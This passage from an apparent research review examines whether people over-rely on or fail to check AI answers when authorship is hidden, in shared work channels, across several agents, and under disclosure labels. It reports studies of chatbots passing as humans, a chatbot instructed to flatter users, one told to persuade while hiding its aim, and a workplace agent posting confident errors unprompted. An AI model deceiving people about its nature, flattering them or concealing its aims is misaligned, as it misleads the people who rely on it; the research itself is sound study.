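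In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people, at random, that all the replies came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels had little effect overall. The doctor label raised trust in the AI's accurate replies but had no reliable effect on trust in its inaccurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, since the main worry about crediting a person with an AI's advice is that it makes errors more believable. But with about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

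### Persuasion by a supposed person

Two experiments on conspiracy theories tested whether an AI is more persuasive when people think it is a person, and their results conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. Each person then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

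Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The description of the speaker made no reliable difference. One group was told the speaker was an "expert", which could also describe an AI. In their final comments, 45% of this group clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Many participants therefore held a false belief about the source, with no detectable effect on how far they changed their minds.

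Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, with 554 people and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Everyone in the two debate groups talked to Claude Sonnet 4, but one group believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers supported the deception with backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points in the deceived group and 7 points in the group that knew it was talking to an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

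The true gap may be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. Including the 87 would have reduced the gap from about 6 points to 4 if they had changed their views as much as the AI-label group did, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their views at all. People who found the arguments unconvincing may well have been more likely to suspect that their partner was a machine, so the exclusions could have made the human label look more effective than it was.

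Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from the earlier result. Health is a more personal topic than many conspiracy theories, and people may have become warier of AI since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. If the second reason is right, hiding an AI's authorship now makes more difference than it used to.

The source may matter less when a message contains good evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people who knew they were talking to an AI. The experiments removed one feature of the conversations at a time. Telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments made it substantially less persuasive. Halving the length of its replies did not, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single tailored message, the version closest to a channel post. A colleague's name might therefore add little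 to an answer that includes reasons and more to an instruction without them, but these experiments didn't test this.

In all three papers, the AI argued against poorly supported beliefs, so a larger change in belief was usually an improvement. The papers measure how much the AI influenced people, not whether people relied on it too much.

### Names and styles in financial advice

An AI's answer can differ from a colleague's in style as well as in its named source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated these two differences in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote three versions of the advice for each of eight personal-finance problems, such as whether to pay off a debt, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning the same. One version was neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant's, one was measured and professional,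 like a financial planner's, and one was informal and drew on experience, like a forum post.

The 285 participants each rated advice on four problems. Some saw correct labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. Overall, they preferred the expert style to the AI style on nine of ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, they still preferred it on eight of ten, and the gap reached 0.60 for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Much of the AI's disadvantage therefore came from the style of the advice. An employee who pastes an AI's answer into a channel will pass on its style too. However, the researchers designed the AI style used in the study, and a real agent may write quite differently.

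Kapadia and colleagues found that false labels and correct AI labels both raised ratings of the AI-style advice compared with no label, though they emphasise the effect of the false labels. The table gives both changes in standard deviations.

| Rating of AI-style advice | Change with a correct AI label | Change with a false human label |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the situation | +0.40 | +0.42 |
| Overall quality | +0.31 | +0.42 |
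| Would trust it | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Would feel comfortable following it | +0.23 | +0.29 |

Only the two changes for fit and the change in quality with a false label were statistically reliable. For someone who mistakes an AI for a person, the relevant comparison is between the two columns, where the differences are small. The false labels included both expert and forum labels. For expert labels alone, the increase over no label was 0.47 for both fit and quality.

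When advice was labeled as coming from an AI, participants rated the expert-style advice as easier to read and less likely to mislead than the AI-style advice. When it was labeled as coming from an expert, they distinguished between the styles mainly on readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people more vigilant, while an expert label encourages them to defer.

An agent's mistakes might be harder to spot under an expert's name, but the experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught one because the advice differed only in style. The researchers present this comparison as descriptive rather than as a test of cause and effect. Participants only said how comfortable they would feel following the advice, and nobody made a financial decision.

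### Less checking

Two studies of programmers measured checking more directly. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers told only half the participants where the code came from. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote it.

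The group told that an AI had written the code fixed 58% of the bugs, and the group not told fixed 45%. The informed participants also spent longer looking closely at the material (254 seconds per task, compared with 207, measured by eye tracking) and reported more effort. With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could account for much of the difference in bugs fixed. Still, the result suggests that people fix fewer bugs when an AI's authorship is hidden, even when they know that the code contains errors.

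In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review code written by people, but falsely labeled some passages as AI-generated. The participants believed that company policy required such labels, so they had reason to think that a person had written the unlabeled code. They looked at labeled code for longer, by up to 60% on complex passages. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line passage.

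Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, but they did not read it more thoroughly. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read line by line, and the label didn't change the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the code but did not score how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have come from the prompt rather than suspicion of AI.

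The interviews suggest why people might check advice less when it appears under a human name. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, since someone made the effort to write it, while the same code from an AI just looks strange. For the same reason, an engineer might excuse an odd command posted in a channel under a senior colleague's name.

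Knowing the source can also help people decide what to check. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants expected AI to make more logic errors and looked for those, while others trusted its logic and looked for poor style. A reader who doesn't know that an AI wrote an answer can't adjust their checks in either way.

Hidden authorship can cause harm even when readers treat each source sensibly. Suppose a mistake wastes 100 minutes and a ten-minute check would catch it. Skipping the check makes sense for a colleague who is wrong 5% of the time, because it wastes only 5 minutes on average, but not for an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, because it wastes 20. Someone who mistakes the agent's answer for the colleague's will therefore skip the check and lose an average of 10 minutes more than if they had checked. If the agent were more accurate than the colleague, the same confusion would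 lead to unnecessary checks instead.

In both studies, the participants' task was to find faults. Most people reading a channel have no such task, so hiding a post's author might make them check it even less, or might make little difference because they would rarely check it anyway.

### Agents that borrow a person's authority

The supposed authors in these experiments were strangers. An agent that posts through an employee's account uses the name of someone its readers know, and possibly someone whose instructions they have to follow. Staff may therefore carry out what looks like a manager's request even if they privately doubt it.

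The nearest field evidence comes from the software company Zapier. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury and colleagues asked employees to judge whether answers came from their chief executive or from an AI trained on the executive's earlier messages. Employees identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed an AI had written them, whoever the real author was. An AI answer mistaken for the chief executive's might therefore seem more helpful than if it were labeled as AI. But employees were guessing who wrote each answer, so they may have suspected an AI because the answer seemed unhelpful.

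*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied "manager clone agents", which imitate a manager's way of communicating and can act on the manager's behalf. In six workshops, 13 managers and 10 other workers wrote and discussed stories about workplaces that used such agents. The results describe what these 23 people expected, not how anyone behaves with a real clone.

Participants expected trust in a manager to carry over to the manager's AI clone. One manager thought a clone would be more credible than a human assistant, who might distort the message. But a manager's reputation comes from their own decisions, which are weak evidence of how accurately an agent will reproduce them. Another participant pointed out that a lifetime of experience won't fit in a knowledge base, so a clone will sometimes say things its manager doesn't want said. A third feared that staff would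 act on a clone's instructions and the manager would later reverse them.

Workers also worried that they wouldn't know whether a message came from the manager or the agent. The right response depends on the source, because a surprising instruction from a manager may reflect information that staff don't have, while one from the agent may be a mistake. One manager proposed that the agent should approve decisions only within limits set in advance and alert her to anything beyond them. Participants also suggested giving workers a protected right to ask for a human.

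Some companies are already trying AI stand-ins for their leaders. According to UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication, Meta hopes employees will feel more connected to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by talking to an AI version of him. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders are more reluctant to let AI assistants communicate for them on sensitive issues than on operational ones. AI stand-ins may therefore appear first in routine discussions about access, schedules and approvals, where staff can act on a wrong answer within minutes.

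### Blame

None of these experiments measured whom people blamed for bad advice, but Hu and colleagues' participants expected disputes over blame. Managers imagined coming back to find themselves blamed for something their agent had said. A worker who revised work on a clone's advice expected to be "the one who takes the fall" if it went wrong. Others thought people would use the agent to excuse their own carelessness.

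Whether the wrong party gets blamed depends on what the named person did. An employee who approves an agent's answer without reading it is more responsible for the result than one whose agent posted without permission, but colleagues may be unable to tell which happened.

Misplaced blame also interferes with learning, because feedback can help people recognise a bad advisor only if they know which advisor was wrong. Suppose Alice posts ten answers of her own, one of them wrong, and ten from an AI, four of them wrong. Colleagues who think she wrote all twenty will see an error rate of 25%, when her own rate is 10% and the AI's is 40%. They may start to doubt Alice's own answers while continuing to trust the same AI's answers under other people's names.

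## What does a shared channel change?

Most of the experiments described so far had one judge and one advisor. In a shared channel, several people read the same answer and see how others react to it, and more than one agent may reply. A reader who spots an error can warn everyone else, but each reader may leave the checking to the others.

### Google's field study

The most direct evidence comes from Google. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams and posted more than 11,000 responses over five months. It had its own account and answered questions when someone tagged it. It also acted without being asked, for example by filing a bug report or suggesting a meeting.

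In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 employees from 11 of the teams. Eleven of the employees were software engineers, and some had used the agent for only a week. The researchers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common any complaint was.

Google was also studying its own agent. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although the researchers who ran the interviews had no part in designing the agent and did not show the developers the raw data. The results are employees' own accounts. The researchers did not measure how often the agent was right or how often people acted on its answers.

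Participants repeatedly complained that Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It regularly cited old or speculative notes in discussions, and one participant said it spoke of them "like it's the law of the land". It also mistook revisions for contradictions. Another participant recalled developers arriving one morning to find many comments about supposed errors in their documents, which distracted them from their work.

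A wrong answer of this kind is hard for an outsider to catch, because the note it cites is real. Someone who was on the project at the time may know that the team later dropped the plan. A shared channel is more likely than a private chat to include such a person, but that person has to read the answer and reply.

Some users had stopped paying attention to the agent. One participant learned early on "not to trust it" and began ignoring its posts, while another felt a need to watch everything it did. A reader who ignores the agent avoids its mistakes but also misses its good answers. Colleagues who still rely on the agent remain exposed to its mistakes, and they have one fewer person who might correct it.

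Participants also struggled to judge what the agent was good at. One said it did some things very well and others very badly, which is unusual in people. For example, an agent might be great at debugging but get social norms wrong. Another said Team Agent had found a bug in a way that probably no human would have tried, but the same unprompted activity had also filled documents with mistaken comments.

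Because of this, a familiar way of judging colleagues could fail with Team Agent. An engineer who can trace an obscure fault can usually tell a current document from an abandoned one, so people reasonably treat success at the first task as a sign of competence at the second. Some teams gave Team Agent low-stakes tasks first, as they would a new employee. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but success on those tasks may not predict how the agent will do on different ones.

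The agent's replies may also have discouraged human ones. One participant described a "bystander effect" when the agent responded to a request for help in a group thread: "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". This participant said the agent was not helping at all. Emoji reactions could cause similar confusion. Another participant said colleagues use them to show that someone has seen or dealt with a message, so a reaction from the agent made it harder to tell whether anyone had.

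If this account is right, the agent's answer can stop a colleague from writing one, which leaves the person who asked with nothing to compare the agent's answer with. But the evidence is one person's explanation of why other people stayed silent, and they may have been busy. Google could test the account by delaying the agent's replies to a random selection of questions and counting how many colleagues answered.

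Some participants moved conversations to private chats without the agent, mostly to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring, or to speak freely. One suspected that their team was using the group chat less. If experienced staff also moved technical discussions elsewhere, the people best able to correct the agent would no longer see its posts.

The agent could also make a channel more useful. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that a colleague had sent a month earlier and that had got lost in the chat. The lead could judge the colleague's document directly, and approved it.

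### How an answer can go unchecked

Suppose ten people read an agent's answer, and each decides independently whether to check it. If each checks with probability p, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)¹⁰. The figures below are illustrative.

| Each reader's chance of checking | Nobody checks, one reader | Nobody checks, ten readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 74% |

If each reader has a 0.3 chance of checking an answer, it is far more likely to be checked with ten readers than with one. But if the presence of others cuts each reader's chance to 0.03, ten readers will leave the answer unchecked 74% of the time, compared with 70% for one person reading alone. The group does worse than that one person only if each reader's chance falls below about 0.035, a drop of more than eightfold.

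Readers in a shared channel don't decide independently whether to check an answer, because they all see the same confident wording and the same link to an internal document. Suppose half of an agent's answers look doubtful and each reader checks those with probability 0.6, while the other half look fine and nobody checks them. The average chance of checking is still 0.3, but half of all answers go unchecked, instead of the 3% expected if readers decided independently. Adding more readers with the same habits won't catch the wrong answers that look fine.

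The checker also has to post the result before anyone acts on the answer. Ten people might read an answer during the day, but the person who asked may act on it within minutes. At Meta, a single employee exposed data by acting on a forum answer.

There is some evidence that people are less careful when they feel others are present. *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) reports eight experiments in which people could verify ambiguous claims. They checked fewer claims when they felt that others were evaluating them too, as on social media. In these social settings, people checked more if they were prompted to be vigilant just beforehand. The experiments tested claims in general, not instructions that participants were about to carry out at work, where people have more reason to check.

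A trial at Meta tested the effect of making a named person responsible for reviewing code. Engineers there sometimes ask a whole team, rather than an individual, to review a change. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, randomly divided 12,500 engineers who wrote such changes into two groups. In one group, whenever an engineer asked only a team for a review, software also assigned one of the three people it ranked as most suitable. This reduced the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed.

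One developer worried that the assigned reviews would take time away from other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no reliable slowdown in reviews that already had a named reviewer. They did not measure whether reviewers found more faults. Meta required at least one reviewer to accept a change before it could go into use, so unclear responsibility could delay a check but not remove it. In a channel, everyone can see an agent's answer even if nobody has checked it, unless the company requires approval before the agent posts.

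Teams often don't know who should check an agent's answers, because nobody owns the agent the way an author owns a code change. One of Google's participants compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people at once. A team could name one person each week to check the agent's answers, much as Meta's software named a reviewer, though the trial doesn't show how many errors this would catch.

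People can also check work without paying full attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked. The robot made no mistakes on the first 240 images, then missed five defects among the last 80.

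Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. The robot group therefore missed about twice as many, although both groups examined nearly the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the boards less attentively. Practice may also explain some of the difference, because students working alone had been finding defects from the start, while the others had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect.

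Either explanation would be a concern for a team whose agent is usually right. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier research in which people put in less effort when they checked after a highly reliable partner, but not after a moderately reliable one. Improving an agent could therefore make its remaining errors less likely to be caught. The improvement may still be worthwhile, since there would be fewer errors to catch.

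Adding a second agent to check the first may not solve the problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), teams of AI agents did worse on safety than single agents. Differences in how often they tested for, discovered and fixed harm explained most of the gap. Putting one agent in charge of safety brought the team's behaviour back to that of a single agent, but giving the team a safety document did not. These results are not evidence about human readers, but a company that asks several agents to review one another's posts may also need to make one of them responsible for safety.

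### Advice from several AIs

Several agents might answer the same question in one thread, and readers may take their agreement as confirmation. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisors. In their main experiment, 260 participants in Japan each predicted either whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again.

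For each of 50 cases, participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were small statistical models called decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each prediction. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from five AIs.

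Whether the AIs agreed had a larger effect than how many there were. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of a three-AI panel when their first answer differed from it.

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two agreed and were right | Two agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
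| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Participants followed unanimous advice much more often, whether it was right or wrong, so agreement reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they switched to unanimous wrong answers at least as often as to unanimous right ones, though these figures are imprecise because unanimous errors were uncommon.

Following the panel was still sensible on average, because the AIs were more likely to be right when they all agreed. On the reoffending and dating tasks, advice from a unanimous panel of three made participants more accurate. With five AIs, accuracy improved on all three tasks when four agreed and one dissented, but not on any of them when the panel split three to two. On the income and reoffending tasks, participants also became less confident after a three-to-two split.

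Tsuchiya and Baba argue that unanimous panels put pressure on people to conform, and that a single dissenting AI relieves it. When one of five AIs disagreed, participants switched to the majority's answer less often than when all five agreed. On the reoffending task, the share fell from 67% to 38%. But a dissenting opinion is also a reason to think the majority might be wrong, so someone who felt no pressure and just counted votes would react the same way. The cases that divided the AIs may also have differed from the others in ways that affected participants directly.

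Some participants described pressure. One wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring", and another described switching based on a majority vote. But average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed were low in every group, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who gave higher ratings reliably switched more in only one of the nine groups. Most participants therefore seem to have treated agreement among the AIs as evidence. In a second experiment with 88 more people, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no reliable difference to participants' accuracy or their reliance on the AIs.

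These participants had to commit to an answer and pass an attention check on each AI's explanation before deciding. Someone scanning a thread may notice only that two agents recommend the same command.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on how groups settle on a shared expression. People in groups with a high proportion of agents were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions, yet least satisfied with the resulting consensus. The researchers attribute this more to conformity with whatever had become central in the group than to persuasion. Agreeing on an expression is a different task from finding a correct answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that people in a thread are convinced because they appear to agree.

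### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

Agreement among advisors is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2% of the time and all three wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer has a 98% chance of being right. If all three repeat the same internal page, they will always agree, but their answer will be right 80% of the time, the same as one agent's.

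Real language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two large sets of test results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, so a company that picks the best models from several suppliers may get less variety than it expects.

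Different AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough.

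The effect on accuracy is easiest to see with averages. If n advisors have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their estimates leaves this share of one advisor's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging three advisors leaves 47% of the variance when their correlation is 0.2 and 85% when it is 0.77. At the higher correlation, adding more advisors of the same kind could never reduce it below 77%.

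Taking a majority vote has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a user would need test results to know which model was best. But a user also couldn't tell from the vote which questions the majority got wrong.

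In a workplace channel, an agent may read another agent's reply before writing its own. Its agreement then adds very little evidence that the reply is correct. A colleague who tests the suggested fix adds much more, because the test could expose an error even if every agent had read the same outdated note. Disagreement is also informative, because if two agents give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

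### Groups that already have an opinion

Colleagues sometimes discuss a problem and settle on an explanation before an agent replies. Experiments with pairs of people suggest that the colleagues may then give the agent's answer too little weight.

*The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) reports an experiment in which people made numerical estimates alone or in pairs, then saw estimates from their peers. The experiment had 252 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*. Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 0.32, and pairs gave it 0.20. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates, which helped explain the difference, but they were no better at judging whether their estimate or the advisor's was more accurate. The pairs' final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had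 weighted the advice as heavily as individuals did.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs should take less advice than individuals. If three people make equally good, independent estimates, each estimate deserves a weight of one-third. A pair's joint estimate already combines two of these estimates, so the pair should give an outside advisor's estimate a weight of 0.33, while an individual should give it 0.50. Pairs fell short of these weights by no more than individuals did.

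In their reply, Minson and Mueller (2013) pointed out that the pairs' estimates didn't combine two independent opinions, because the partners had talked without first committing to separate estimates, as people often do at work. The joint estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two individuals' separate estimates. Minson and Mueller also calculated that pairs should have given an individual's advice a weight of about 0.53, which was not reliably different from 0.50. On these figures, the pairs' extra resistance to advice was a mistake.

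The reply answers the objection for these pairs, but the objection would still apply to a group whose members had each formed a view before talking. In a channel, people usually read the earlier replies before writing their own. Three colleagues who endorse the first explanation in a thread may therefore feel as sure as three independent experts, even though they know little more than the first person did. If an agent then posts a correct answer that contradicts them, they could easily dismiss it.

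The advice in these experiments came from other people, so pairs might discount an AI agent's advice by a different amount. The timing of the agent's reply probably matters too. An agent that answers within seconds will often post before colleagues have agreed on anything, while one tagged at the end of a long discussion has to overcome an opinion the group already shares. Asking two engineers to write down their diagnoses before they read the thread would give the team a more independent check on both the agent's answer and the group's.

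## Do disclosure labels change how much people rely on AI?

Telling people they are talking to an AI usually does little to reduce its influence. Two large experiments on chatbots found this in 2026, and an earlier one found the same for written messages. In one of the 2026 experiments, influence fell by about half when people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. But all three experiments measured opinions and intentions, so they can't show whether labels help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

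People want labels for different reasons. A company might want its staff to rely on an agent less, or to rely on it more selectively, by acting on its right answers and catching its wrong ones. Or it might want accountability, so that everyone knows who is responsible for a post and can track how often the agent is wrong. A label can help with accountability even if nobody treats the answer differently.

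### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that agreed with and flattered users even when they were wrong. Each of 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The labels were banners shown above the chat for the whole conversation. Three groups each saw a different banner, and one group saw none.

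The table shows how each banner changed participants' answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No reliable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
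| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain identity label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, made it seem less objective, and made participants less keen to use it again. But neither warning had a statistically reliable effect on how convinced participants were that they had been right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends, even when they had read that the chatbot might flatter them.

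The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest meaningful effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on belief in being right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have had a small but meaningful effect. The estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 are also close to the statistically reliable fall of 0.11 in trust in the chatbot's competence. The results rule out a large effect on influence.

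Earlier studies compared flattering and neutral chatbots and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. Everyone in this experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so nobody can calculate what share of that effect the warnings removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. The warning itself may make people think they understand the system, which could make them more comfortable following its advice.

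An employee who asks an agent whether a risky plan sounds sensible is in a similar position to these participants, though in a shared channel colleagues can see the agent's answer and object if it agrees. The results are less relevant to an employee who asks for a command to fix a fault, because the employee has given no opinion for the agent to flatter and can test the command.

### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

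The other 2026 experiment compared an identity label with a detailed disclosure, which adds information useful for judging the message, such as the AI's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for an assigned position using facts and evidence. The researchers also instructed it to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

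| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants had to view a card for at least ten seconds stating that their conversation partner was an AI, and banners above and below the chat repeated this identity label. Afterwards, 97.8% correctly remembered the label. In the main analysis, its effect on persuasion was only 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to 2.

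The label probably had no effect because it gave participants almost no new information. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% of people said when asked that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

Suppose 2% of participants would have mistaken the chatbot for a person, and that learning the truth would have cancelled its whole effect on them. The average shift would then have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6, or about 0.25 points. The experiment could only estimate the effect to within two points either way, so it would not have detected that drop. It therefore shows that reminding people of something they know doesn't protect them, but leaves open whether a label helps when it corrects a mistaken belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly note that their results don't settle whether labels are useful in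 feeds where readers may not know who or what produced the content.

The detailed disclosure gave participants new information. It warned them that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to conceal that aim, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted the instructions. Compared with the identity label alone, this reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. Participants silently argued with the chatbot more and found it more manipulative, though not noticeably more annoying. They also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they did not simply give up on the conversation early.

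The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose would make most people suspicious, but an ordinary workplace agent has no such instructions. If it is only instructed to answer questions using the team's documentation, publishing its instructions may have little effect on how much people rely on it. Publishing them would matter more if, for example, a help-desk agent had been instructed to discourage staff from requesting human support.

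Readers of a channel may also see the same disclosure every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect could fade as people get used to it. They also warn that a disclosure can mislead if whoever runs the system lies about its purpose.

Halving an AI's influence doesn't necessarily improve people's judgment. Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, and some participants may have resisted good arguments. Whether people check the claims would be better evidence of their judgment. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a study of news disclosures in which detailed notices about AI use and human oversight led people to check sources more, but also reduced their trust and subscriptions. For a team worried about wrong answers, more checking could well be worth some loss of trust.

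### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for a shared channel where authorship is unclear, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were not told who wrote it.

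In this study, the label did change who people thought had written the message. Without it, 39% thought a person had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had. Yet the message was just as persuasive. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale across all three groups, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The label also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

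The label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points on average, based on the 95% confidence interval. It changed what about 64% of people believed about the author. If it affected only those people, it could have reduced persuasion among them by up to 2.7 points on average (1.7/0.64), just over a quarter of the message's average effect. So the experiment rules out a collapse in influence among people who learn that an AI wrote a message, but not a modest fall.

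Gallegos and colleagues made two choices that may have made a penalty for AI authorship less likely. They described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than "AI-generated", and they used messages built on evidence and expert opinion. They also corrected any factual errors beforehand, so participants had no wrong messages to reject and the experiment couldn't test whether the label reduced over-reliance.

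Among people who believed the label they saw, the AI label was 1.8 points less persuasive than the human label, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among older participants, the gap was 3.1 points and reliable. Ballot and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction in an experiment on health conspiracy theories. People may therefore give somewhat more weight to an AI's answer posted under a colleague's name than to one labeled as AI, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

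Labels more clearly affect how accurate a text seems. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a version that ended with a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. This label came after the text, like the disclaimer in the footer of the Meta agent's post.

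The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. It had no reliable effect on concern about online misinformation or on support for the policy, perhaps because a single article rarely shifts views on welfare, labeled or not.

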